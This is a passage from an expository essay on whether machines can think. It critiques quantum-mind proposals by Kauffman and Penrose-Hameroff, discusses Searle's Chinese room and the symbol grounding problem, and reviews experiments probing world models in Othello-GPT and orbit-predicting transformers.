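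So the argument already has a serious gap at its second step. The quantum proposal could still be true, but it loses much of its motivation.

### Between quantum and classical

Quantum mechanics gives each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, which can be negative. The probability of the outcome is the square of the amplitude's size, a rule that the physicist Max Born introduced in 1926. When a particle can reach the same spot by two routes, physicists add the two amplitudes and then square the size of the sum. If the amplitudes are 0.5 and −0.5, the sum is zero and the particle never arrives, although it could if only one route were open. Physicists say that, before a measurement, the particle is in a superposition of the two routes.

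This interference depends on coherence, a stable relation between the amplitudes. If an air molecule carries off information about which route the particle took, the interference disappears and the probabilities add instead, giving 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This loss of coherence, called decoherence, explains why tables and teacups don't show interference.

Kauffman proposes that the mind is a coherent quantum system in the brain. When it decoheres, it leaves the brain in one classical state or another without ever pushing on matter, and he calls this an "acausal" consequence. To do this more than once, the system must be able to recover its coherence. Kauffman points to the mathematician Peter Shor, who showed that quantum computers can correct the damage done by decoherence. However, Shor's method requires a precise series of operations and a supply of fresh particles in known states, and nobody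 has found anything like that in a cell.

It is also hard to see why decoherence should count as the mind doing something, since it happens all the time in things without minds, such as a hot cup of coffee. And although the physical state of a quantum system doesn't determine the outcome of a measurement, it does determine the probability of each outcome. If the mind doesn't change those probabilities, it has as little to do as it had in classical physics. If it does change them, then the Born rule, which gives the probabilities, is wrong, and careful experiments should be able to show it.

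The poised realm itself is respectable physics. In *Quantum biology on the edge of quantum chaos*, Vattay, Kauffman and Niiranen (2012) modelled a ring of 25 light-absorbing molecules that pass energy to one another. They varied how much the molecules' energy levels differed. When the differences were small, energy travelled easily round the ring but coherence faded quickly. When they were large, coherence lasted up to 60 times longer than at the boundary between the two regimes, but the energy hardly moved. Near the boundary, energy could travel and keep some of its coherence.

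Vattay and Kauffman (2013), in *Evolutionary Design in Biological Quantum Computing*, then studied a real structure, the FMO complex, which carries light energy in green sulphur bacteria. In their model, energy reached its destination in about 3.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) when they included energy lost to the surroundings, and in about 7 when they didn't. They proposed a computer based on the same principle, which would represent the values of a function as energy levels. The energy would spend the most time at the lowest level, revealing the function's minimum. They expected this computer to be 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than current processors.

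People already use ordinary programs to find the minimum of a function, so this would be a difference of degree. The researchers also did all their calculations numerically, with standard equations, and a Turing machine can compute all the physics they describe. The state of the 25-molecule ring, for example, is a table of 625 numbers that a digital computer can update step by step.

Simulating a quantum system does become much harder as the system grows. A system of 50 particles with two states each has about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and one of 300 has more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on large, long-lived superpositions, ordinary computers might never simulate it in practice. But a quantum computer could, and theorists have shown that quantum computers can compute only the functions that Turing machines can. Quantum computers are just much faster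 at computing some of those functions.

Kauffman made a separate argument in 2009, adapted from the philosopher Karl Popper, that decoherence obeys no law. According to special relativity, an event can have causes that are too far away for any signal from them to have reached an observer beforehand. For example, two entangled particles may fly off to distant detectors, and an observer at the starting point can't know what they will meet. Kauffman concludes that no law maps the present onto the future. But the observer's ignorance doesn't show that there is no law, since an observer would be just as ignorant in a universe that obeyed Newton's laws and had a speed limit on signals.

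### Neither determined nor random

In 2014, Kauffman used entangled particles, whose measured properties are linked, to argue that something can be neither determined nor random. Each measurement changes the odds for the next, so the outcomes are not fixed in advance, but they are not independent like coin tosses either.

Suppose that a first particle is equally likely to come out "up" or "down". If it is up, the second is down 90% of the time, and if it is down, the second is up 90% of the time. The four possible results then have these probabilities:

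| First | Second | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | 5% |
| up | down | 45% |
| down | up | 45% |
| down | down | 5% |

A program with a source of random numbers can reproduce the table in two lines. It draws the first result, then uses it to choose the odds for the second. Most people would call the results random with unequal odds. The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that two separate programs can't reproduce the statistics of some entangled particles if they can't communicate, but a single program that simulates both particles can. A language model works much like the two-line program, since each token it draws changes the probabilities for the next. If linked probabilities were enough to make a system non-algorithmic, a language model with a quantum random source would be non-algorithmic too.

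Kauffman relies most on an extreme case, in which the odds for each particle go to 100% or 0%. He argues that the outcomes are then not random but are still free, because measurement is undetermined. But an outcome with a probability of 100% is determined. His example combines chance with determination in varying proportions, and he hasn't shown that anything else is involved.

Real randomness also wouldn't let a brain compute more than a Turing machine can. A random process could produce a sequence that no algorithm generates, but in 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that giving a Turing machine a fair coin to toss doesn't let it reliably compute any new functions.

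Kauffman wants this step to lead to responsible free will. He sees that a purely random event in the brain would not make a person responsible for a killing. He draws support from the Strong Free Will Theorem of the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen. It shows, given a few assumptions from physics, that if the past doesn't determine which measurements two experimenters choose, it doesn't determine how the particles respond either. Conway and Kochen say that the particles "decide", and Kauffman takes the word seriously enough to suggest that electrons may have preferences and a responsible will of their own. But "free" in the theorem means only that the past doesn't fix the response. Kauffman noticed that the theorem assumes the experimenters are free, and he tried to remove the circularity by letting random quantum events choose the measurements. This removes the circularity, but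 it still gives him only indeterminism, which is not enough for responsibility.

### Possibilities and the excluded middle

Another of Kauffman's arguments is based on logic. He believes that reality contains possibilities as well as actual things, and that measurement makes possibilities actual. The physicist Werner Heisenberg had proposed a similar idea, which he called "potentia". Kauffman takes from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce the idea that possibilities don't obey the law of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. For example, it is not a contradiction to say that "the photon possibly did and possibly did not go through the left slit".

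In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) apply this to the possible uses of objects, which they also argue no one can list. An analogue computer, as they define it, models a thing by sharing its structure. Every classical system obeys the laws of excluded middle and non-contradiction (nothing is both true and false), but possible uses do not. They conclude no classical system can model possible uses, so a mind that sees them can't be purely classical. They say the claim seems new and "must survive severe critique".

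Statements about possibility probably obey the law of the excluded middle like any others. The negation of "possibly A" is "not possibly A", rather than "possibly not A". For example, either it is possible to crack a coconut on an engine block or it isn't. Logicians have had exact, consistent systems for reasoning about possibility for about a century.

A model also needn't share every property of what it models. A chess program, for example, stores dozens of moves, of which it can play only one. It represents these incompatible possibilities by keeping them in different places in its memory, each in a definite state. Whether a computer can find uses that nobody has described to it is a harder question, but the law of the excluded middle has no bearing on the answer.

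Kauffman may now rely less on quantum theory. In a later interview, *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, he still maintains that AI cannot invent the new kinds of possibility that living things create, but he argues from the way evolution finds new functions for old organs. He presents this as going beyond both Newtonian and quantum physics.

### How long coherence lasts in a brain

Whether the brain is partly quantum is a question for measurement and calculation. The best-known calculation is in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, where the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) estimated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing.

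When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is about 10 nanometres thick. In a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be both inside and outside the cell. The water molecules and ions around them have quantum wavelengths of about 0.03 nanometres, so even one collision would reveal which side an ion was on. Each ion has a collision about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so with a million ions the first collision comes after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds and ends the superposition. The brain's own processes take far longer, between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

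Tegmark also considered microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, because Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that the proteins in them enter superpositions of slightly different shapes. Since mass curves space and time, each superposition also involves two slightly different curvatures, which Penrose thinks is unstable. In their theory, the superposition eventually collapses by itself, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem also requires the collapse to be non-computable. Tegmark estimated that superpositions in microtubules last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is much too short for this process.

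Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* They agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, and said that no current theory requires it. But they argued that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He had assumed a superposition of positions about 24 nanometres apart, whereas the Penrose–Hameroff theory only needs atomic nuclei to be displaced by about their own width, some ten million times less. They also pointed out that his formula makes coherence last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experiments find. Their corrections raised the estimated coherence time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They thought it might reach a hundredth or even a tenth of a second if the gel inside cells also keeps the water around microtubules ordered.

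Much of the improvement comes from the tiny displacement, since in Tegmark's formula a distance ten million times smaller means a time ten million times longer. But atoms in a warm protein jiggle by tens of thousands of times the width of a nucleus, so it is hard to see how such a small shift could affect what the protein does.

The revised times are also barely long enough. Hagan and colleagues calculate that a superposition of a billion tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules, would take 500 milliseconds to collapse under gravity, but their most optimistic estimate of how long coherence lasts is 100 milliseconds. Larger superpositions collapse sooner. If the collapse time falls in proportion to the number of tubulins, the theory would need at least five billion of them to stay coherent together.

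Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, found the Penrose–Hameroff theory incompatible with decoherence, but thought Tegmark had gone too far in dismissing every quantum theory of the brain on the basis of a few cases. Henry Stapp answered Tegmark in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) with a theory that relies on strong decoherence and doesn't treat the brain as a quantum computer. Kauffman's theory is also partly protected from Tegmark's objection, because his quantum mind is supposed to lose coherence constantly. But it must also regain coherence, and the faster coherence disappears, the more often this has to happen.

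### Leaves and microtubules

Kauffman's main evidence that coherence can survive in living things came from photosynthesis. In 2007, experiments on light-harvesting proteins found oscillating signals that researchers took for coherence between electrons, lasting over 700 femtoseconds at −196 °C. In 2009 Kauffman described this duration as almost a nanosecond. He also wrote that light takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, and concluded that a quantum mind working on the timescale of neurons was probably feasible.

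Both figures are badly wrong. A nanosecond is a million femtoseconds, so 700 femtoseconds is less than a thousandth of a nanosecond, and light crosses a brain in under a nanosecond. Kauffman thought coherence would have to last about a million times longer to matter to neurons, but the real factor is over a billion.

The interpretation of the experiments has changed too. In 2017, Hong-Guang Duan and colleagues found that electronic coherence in the FMO complex lasted only about 60 femtoseconds at room temperature. They concluded that photosynthesis doesn't depend on it. *Quantum biology revisited*, a 2020 review by a large group of specialists, attributed the long-lived signals mainly to vibrations of the molecules. Quantum mechanics still governs how a leaf absorbs light, as it governs all chemistry, but photosynthesis is no longer a good example of long-lasting coherence in warm, wet tissue.

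The evidence for microtubules is somewhat stronger. In 2023, Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that light energy travels about 6.6 nanometres along them, further than standard theory predicted, and that two anaesthetics shorten the distance. In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs that, at room temperature, the light-absorbing parts of microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect called superradiance. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) includes both groups' work in its survey of the evidence. In another 2024 experiment, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under anaesthetic gas.

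These results make microtubules more interesting than Tegmark's calculation suggested. But 6.6 nanometres is shorter than one pair of tubulins, and none of the experiments found superpositions lasting milliseconds. The result with rats may show that anaesthetics act on microtubules, which could be true even if microtubules were entirely classical.

The gravitational part of the theory has fared worse. In 2021, Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported using a detector under an Italian mountain to look for the faint radiation that the simplest model of gravitational collapse predicts. They saw too little for that model to be right. Penrose's own proposal doesn't specify how collapse happens in enough detail for the same test to rule it out. Even if someone found long-lived superpositions in microtubules, a Turing machine could still compute their behavior under ordinary quantum mechanics. It would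 be unable to do so only if Penrose's extra assumption about collapse were also true.

### The sigma figures

Kauffman and Roli describe the evidence for a quantum mind as very strong, with statistical significance between 5.2 and 7.3 sigma. Physicists usually ask for 5 sigma before they announce a new particle, so these figures sound decisive. They come from parapsychology, through Radin and Kauffman (2021), in *Is Brain-Mind Quantum?*

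The 7.3 sigma figure comes from random number generators around the world, whose output reportedly becomes less random during major public events such as Nelson Mandela's death. The 5.2 sigma figure combines 28 experiments in which people tried to influence the pattern light makes after passing through two slits. Kauffman and Roli put the odds of getting such a result by chance at one in 50 million, but 5.2 sigma corresponds to about one in ten million.

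A sigma figure measures how unlikely a result would be if only chance were at work. It doesn't account for faulty equipment, unpublished failures or choices about which data to count. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported a 6-sigma result showing neutrinos travelling faster than light, which turned out to be caused by a badly connected cable.

There are specific reasons to suspect such problems here. Someone has to decide which public events count and when each one begins and ends. In 2006, Holger Bösch and colleagues analyzed 380 laboratory studies of random number generators and found that smaller studies reported larger effects, which would happen if researchers tended not to publish failures. Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried commissioned Dean Radin, who had reported the original two-slit effect, to repeat the experiment blind in 10,000 trials. They reported in 2019 that the effect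 didn't reappear, but that sham sessions with nobody present produced a statistically significant result. Radin and his colleagues dispute this reading. Still, a method that produces positive results with nobody present can't support a claim about minds.

Quantum mechanics wouldn't explain these effects even if they were real. Kauffman and Roli suggest that entanglement would allow telepathy, but by a theorem of quantum mechanics, entanglement alone can't carry a message. Measuring one particle doesn't change the odds for the other until someone compares the results. A mind that could shift those odds would be evidence against current quantum mechanics.

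### Aaronson's ghost

The volume that contains Kauffman's chapter also includes Scott Aaronson's essay "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine". Aaronson also connects quantum physics with free will, but he assumes much less about the brain. He asks whether anyone could scan a living person well enough to predict what that person will do. He doesn't suggest that people can compute anything a Turing machine can't.

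The obstacle he has in mind is the no-cloning theorem, under which no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a copier works perfectly on a particle in state 0, producing the pair 00, and on a particle in state 1, producing 11. If it receives a superposition with amplitudes 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, quantum mechanics requires it to treat each part as it would by itself, so the result has amplitude 0.6 for 00 and 0.8 for 11. Two separate copies of the original would also have an amplitude of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for each of 01 and 10. The copier has produced an entangled pair, and neither particle is a copy of the original.

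If people's choices sometimes depend on such states, a scanner could not record everything that matters without disturbing it. A tiny quantum event, such as one that opens a channel in a nerve cell's membrane, would only have to grow into a different decision now and then, so the brain would not need to keep anything coherent for long. Tegmark's calculation is therefore a much weaker objection to Aaronson's idea than to Penrose's.

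Aaronson doesn't think ordinary quantum chance would make anyone free, because someone who knew the odds could still predict a person's behavior statistically, as physicists do with radioactive atoms. He speculates that some quantum states have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that nobody could assign odds to them even in principle. He presents this as a possibility for science to investigate, and a machine that reliably predicted people's behavior would refute it.

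If Kauffman is right, a digital computer that couldn't forecast a person's next decision might still think as well as that person, as with chaos. People could still save a program, copy it and run it again from the same point with the same random numbers, which nobody could do to a human being. That would be a difference in kind, but it has nothing to do with how well either thinks. An engineer could probably remove it by building a computer whose choices depended on quantum states that nobody could copy.

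## Symbols and meaning

A Turing machine that adds two numbers responds only to which symbols are on its tape and in what order. Philosophers call these matters syntax, and what symbols mean semantics. The word "hamburger" has nine letters, which is a fact about syntax, and refers to a kind of food, which is a fact about semantics. The same letters can have different meanings, as "gift" does in English, where it means a present, and in German, where it means poison. Kauffman relies on this distinction between syntax and semantics when he calls Turing machines "merely syntactic". The best-known argument based on it is in *Minds, brains, and programs*, by the American philosopher John Searle (1980).

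### The man in the room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Whether he ate it isn't stated, but such a program could answer that he didn't, because its programmers had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some people in AI concluded from this that the program understood the story.

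Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He uses the rules to match characters by shape alone and to choose which ones to pass out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a script, a story and some questions, or that he is passing out answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, so Searle concludes that running the program wouldn't give a computer any understanding either.

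Searle therefore grants the machine a perfect match in performance, and no test score can refute him. In 1984 he put the wider point as a short argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for contents.

Therefore programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

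Searle uses the room to support premise 3. The words "by themselves" make the conclusion weaker than many people suppose. Searle thought that some machines can think, since he considered people to be biological machines. He also allowed that materials other than neurons might have the right causal powers, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll. To show that no digital computer could understand anything, he would need the further premise that chips lack these powers. He was sure that water pipes and toilet paper lack them, but he gave no test for which materials have them.

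### Three replies

Many critics answer that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This argument assumes that a person must understand whatever any system inside that person understands. Jack Copeland points out that this needn't be so, since part of a brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even though the person catching it couldn't solve them. The philosopher David Cole adds that if people asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would express someone else's memories and opinions, not Searle's. If anyone understood those answers,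 it would therefore be someone other than Searle.

Intuitions about a person who has memorised such a program are also hard to trust. To run the LLaMa model from the Turing-test trials, Searle would have to memorise 405 billion weights and do roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of them for every token. At one operation a second, a single token would take about 26,000 years. Dennett thinks anything so slow would not be intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right that slow understanding would still be understanding. Even so, people who picture a man flicking through a rule book are imagining a very different process.

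None of this shows that the system understands Chinese, and Searle fairly complained that his critics had assumed it. But he was trying to prove that programs can't produce understanding, and premise 3 remains unproved because the man's inability to understand Chinese doesn't prove that the system can't understand it.

Another reply puts the computer in a robot with cameras, arms and legs. The robot could then learn the word for hamburger as children do, by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle answered that a camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could process them and send out others that moved the robot's legs, without knowing about the camera or the legs. He also pointed out that this reply gives up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation, because it adds causal connections to the outside world.

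Searle is right about that concession, but he again looks for understanding in the man. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that even if a man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and things, that doesn't show that every kind is wrong. According to several theories of meaning, a state of a brain or a chip represents kiwis if kiwis cause it in the right way. If one of these theories is true, a digital machine could have states with meaning, although its program alone would not give them that meaning. Searle rejected such theories, and their defenders disagree about what counts as the right way.

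A third group of critics suggested a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In response, Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the system copies only the pattern of firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states.

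The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that no neuron understands English either, though a whole brain does. They compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see.

A gradual version of the example is more awkward for Searle. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, and she goes on talking as before. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that on Searle's view she would eventually stop meaning anything by her words, although nobody would hear a difference. Searle's defenders can accept this, but then they have to explain how understanding evolved if creatures without it could behave in exactly the same way. They might answer that evolution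 had only living cells to use, and that cells which produce the behaviour also produce the understanding. That is possible, but it is a guess about biology that the Chinese room example doesn't support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on whether Searle's argument is sound.

### Storms and sums

Searle also made an argument that doesn't depend on the Chinese room. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to make anyone wet, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

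But some imitations are the real thing. An artificial heart pumps real blood, and a computer simulating a clerk who adds 17 and 25 produces the actual sum, 42. David Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is an instance of it if being that sort of thing depends only on how the parts are organised. By this rule, a simulated storm is not a storm because rain depends on water, but a computer's sum is a real sum because sums don't depend on any particular material.

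Chalmers also parodied the argument from syntax. In his version, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The parody shows that a running program is a physical process, with powers that a list of instructions doesn't have. But it can't show that thinking depends only on organisation, because a cake's crumbliness comes partly from the flour.

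Much of what people call thinking seems more like adding numbers than like a storm. A computer that simulates a storm produces no rain, but a proof that a machine finds is a real proof, and an accurate translation is accurate whatever produced it. Proofs and translations are patterns of symbols, so a computer can output them unchanged.

Searle would not have agreed that a computer can even add. He wrote that a computer that prints "4" in reply to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that, for people who think computers only simulate thought, a computer's calculation is also only "as-if" calculation. But a clerk who has forgotten what the columns stand for can still get the right total. Adding correctly is different from knowing what the numbers are about, and only the first is clearly possible for a machine through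 its organisation alone.

Searle held that a state with real meaning must at least be able to become conscious. If understanding a sentence is partly an experience, a simulated mind might lack it for the same reason that a simulated storm lacks rain, and might also lack the feelings that Jefferson wanted behind a machine's sonnet. Dennett replies that Searle confuses meaning something with being aware of meaning it. If Dennett is right, the comparison with storms may hold for the feeling of understanding but not for the ability to reason about hamburgers.

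### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into a research problem, the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than only a meaning "parasitic" on the people who interpret them, as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. He compared a symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters and never to the things they refer to.

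Harnad's solution starts from the senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he thought "iconic" representations, which resemble the patterns reaching the sense organs, let a creature tell inputs apart. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that identify a kind of thing. Names for those kinds are the first grounded symbols, and combining them can ground the rest. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse".

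Harnad expected neural networks to do the recognising. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his target was therefore narrower than Searle's, since Searle meant his argument to cover networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad also thought the grounding problem could be solved. Even so, in *Language Writ Large* (2024), he holds that ChatGPT lacks direct grounding in sensing and acting. He suggests that it does as well as it does partly because of helpful biases in language itself, which appear only at a very large scale.

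In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) apply the problem to systems that learn from text. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker might intend to communicate with it, usually about the world outside language. A model that only predicts text is trained on many examples of *e* and none of *i*. They argue that it therefore can't learn how the two are related, however much text it gets.

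Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies from statistical patterns, without ever seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself. It can manage small talk, but when she describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can only send something vague like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question about a bear.

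Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system that learned only from text would fail a sensitive enough test. Current language models give sensible answers about bears and catapults. These answers don't clearly refute the prediction, because developers also train many models on images, sound, and the results of the models' own actions, such as whether code they wrote ran correctly. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn some meaning from such data.

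That concession is more significant than it looks. Bender and Koller also imagined a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, and argued that it wouldn't learn what programs do because it would never see inputs paired with outputs. Colleagues pointed out that this code contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that the model could use these only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. But working out what the code returns already helps a model predict the next token in a unit test. Ordinary text also contains such pairs, as when recipes on a cookery forum are followed by complaints about how they turned out.

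"Climbing towards NLU" also argues that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep having new things to say. This overlooks generalisation, since a network that has learned to add doesn't need to have stored every sum.

Text contains information about the world because the world helped to cause it. Suppose people mention two towns together more often the closer the towns are. Counting these mentions then gives rough distances, and the distances between enough towns determine a map, except for its scale and whether it is rotated or mirrored. Sentences containing "north" or "miles" could help determine these too. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of many places from a language model's internal activity.

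*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that such patterns may be enough to ground a model's words, provided that the right things caused the patterns. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they work with material that people have already made meaningful by interacting with the world. Both accounts are compatible with the idea that chairs affect people, people write about chairs, and models learn from that writing, but they differ on whether the words keep their meaning through this process.

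People can often use words meaningfully with only indirect contact with the things they refer to. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people can still talk about him because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him. People do have direct contact with other things, however. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chair, whose meaning for people includes their experience of chairs. A model that has learned only from text has no direct contact with anything, and it is unclear whether indirect contact could be enough to give all its words meaning at once. Photographs and robot bodies supply some of the missing contact, though Searle would say that they supply only more symbols.

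### A board inside the network

Experiments can address part of this dispute, since researchers can examine what a network represents. In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the discs they capture. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports on Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves from written lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

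The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify what was on each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it could reconstruct the board. A probe may pick up information that the main network never uses, so they also altered the internal activity to represent a different position. The predicted moves changed to suit it.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT's internal code for the board was simpler than it had first appeared. The network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, which makes sense because it predicts both players' moves. Each of these states corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal values, so adding a suitable list of numbers to those values can change who owns a disc in the network's representation.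 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which uses 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 artificial ones, takes such results as evidence that these models learn the structure of the game rather than just memorising patterns.

Othello-GPT was trained to predict symbols, and it built a model of the game that generated them. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that such a network can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. If the meaning of a state comes from its role among other states, there is a good case that Othello-GPT represents a board. If meaning requires contact with actual discs, it doesn't, because its internal board would equally match a stadium of people who sit and stand by the same rules. But Othello is an easy case because a person can learn everything that matters about it from written symbols alone, which isn't true of hamburgers.

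A network may also have a model of its subject and make little use of it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few examples, and tested how they labelled new ones. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different positions. On these two measures, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the design that most language models use) scored 0.703 and 0.624 after learning to play Othello. A transformer that had not learned the game scored 0.708 and 0.843. Four other kinds of network improved on the first measure after learning the game but got worse on the second.

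The networks seem to have treated different positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained some of the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because a probe can find a board in the network even if the network relies on something cruder when it learns a new task.

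### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets would discover the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences, each from a simulated solar system, or 20 billion tokens in all. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

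According to Newton, the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

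This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of why the predictions hold, but weaker evidence that networks differ from people. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and nobody concludes that Kepler's symbols meant nothing to him.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, and the network never fully learned which were close together. A probe could recover positions from its tokens with an R² of only about 0.86, and without accurate distances a network can't easily learn a law that depends on them.

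Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the training data to make the network more robust. Finally, they varied how many past positions it could use, and probed it for the shape of the orbit and for the force:

| Past positions available | Orbit's shape (R²) | Force (R²) |
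|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it computed the force. There is a simple reason for this. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A planet whose coordinate goes from 10 to 12 will next reach 14 if nothing pulls on it. If it reaches only 13.5, the pull accounts for the missing 0.5. A network that sees just two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing something proportional to the force, so the researchers' setup strongly favoured Newton's approach. The network also had an easier task than the earlier network. It dealt with a single planet and a sun of fixed strength, so it didn't have to learn how force depends on mass.

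The experiment shows that trained networks don't inevitably miss Newton's law, since changing the data and the design was enough to produce an internal quantity that closely tracked the force. But the probe can't show that this quantity is about gravity. In classical physics, the attraction between opposite electric charges follows the same inverse-square rule, so the same network could describe one charged particle circling another. The network's connection to planets comes from the researchers' choice of data, which is the kind of outside interpretation that Harnad wanted to do without.

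Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had found the mechanism would also work on cases unlike any in its training. A comet that passes the sun once and never returns would be a good test, because its path isn't an ellipse. The network that had learned to continue ellipses would probably predict the comet's path incorrectly, even though it was the more accurate of the two on ordinary orbits.

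## Skill, common sense and the problem of relevance

Critics of thinking machines have long argued that no list of facts and rules could cover most everyday behaviour. Such behaviour doesn't depend on just a few quantities that a physicist can list, as a comet's path does. Turing called one version of this argument "the argument from informality of behaviour".

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

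Turing's example was a traffic light. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a fault might make both lights come on together. It is probably safest to stop, though stopping may cause some other difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every such case. The argument he attributed to his critics goes further:

1. If people had a complete set of rules of conduct, they would be machines.
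2. They have no such set.

Therefore people are not machines.

This argument is invalid, because something without rules of conduct may still be a machine, just as an animal that isn't a cat may still be a mammal. Turing suspected that the critics were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A person can be aware of a rule of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", and act on it. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to the human body, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him.

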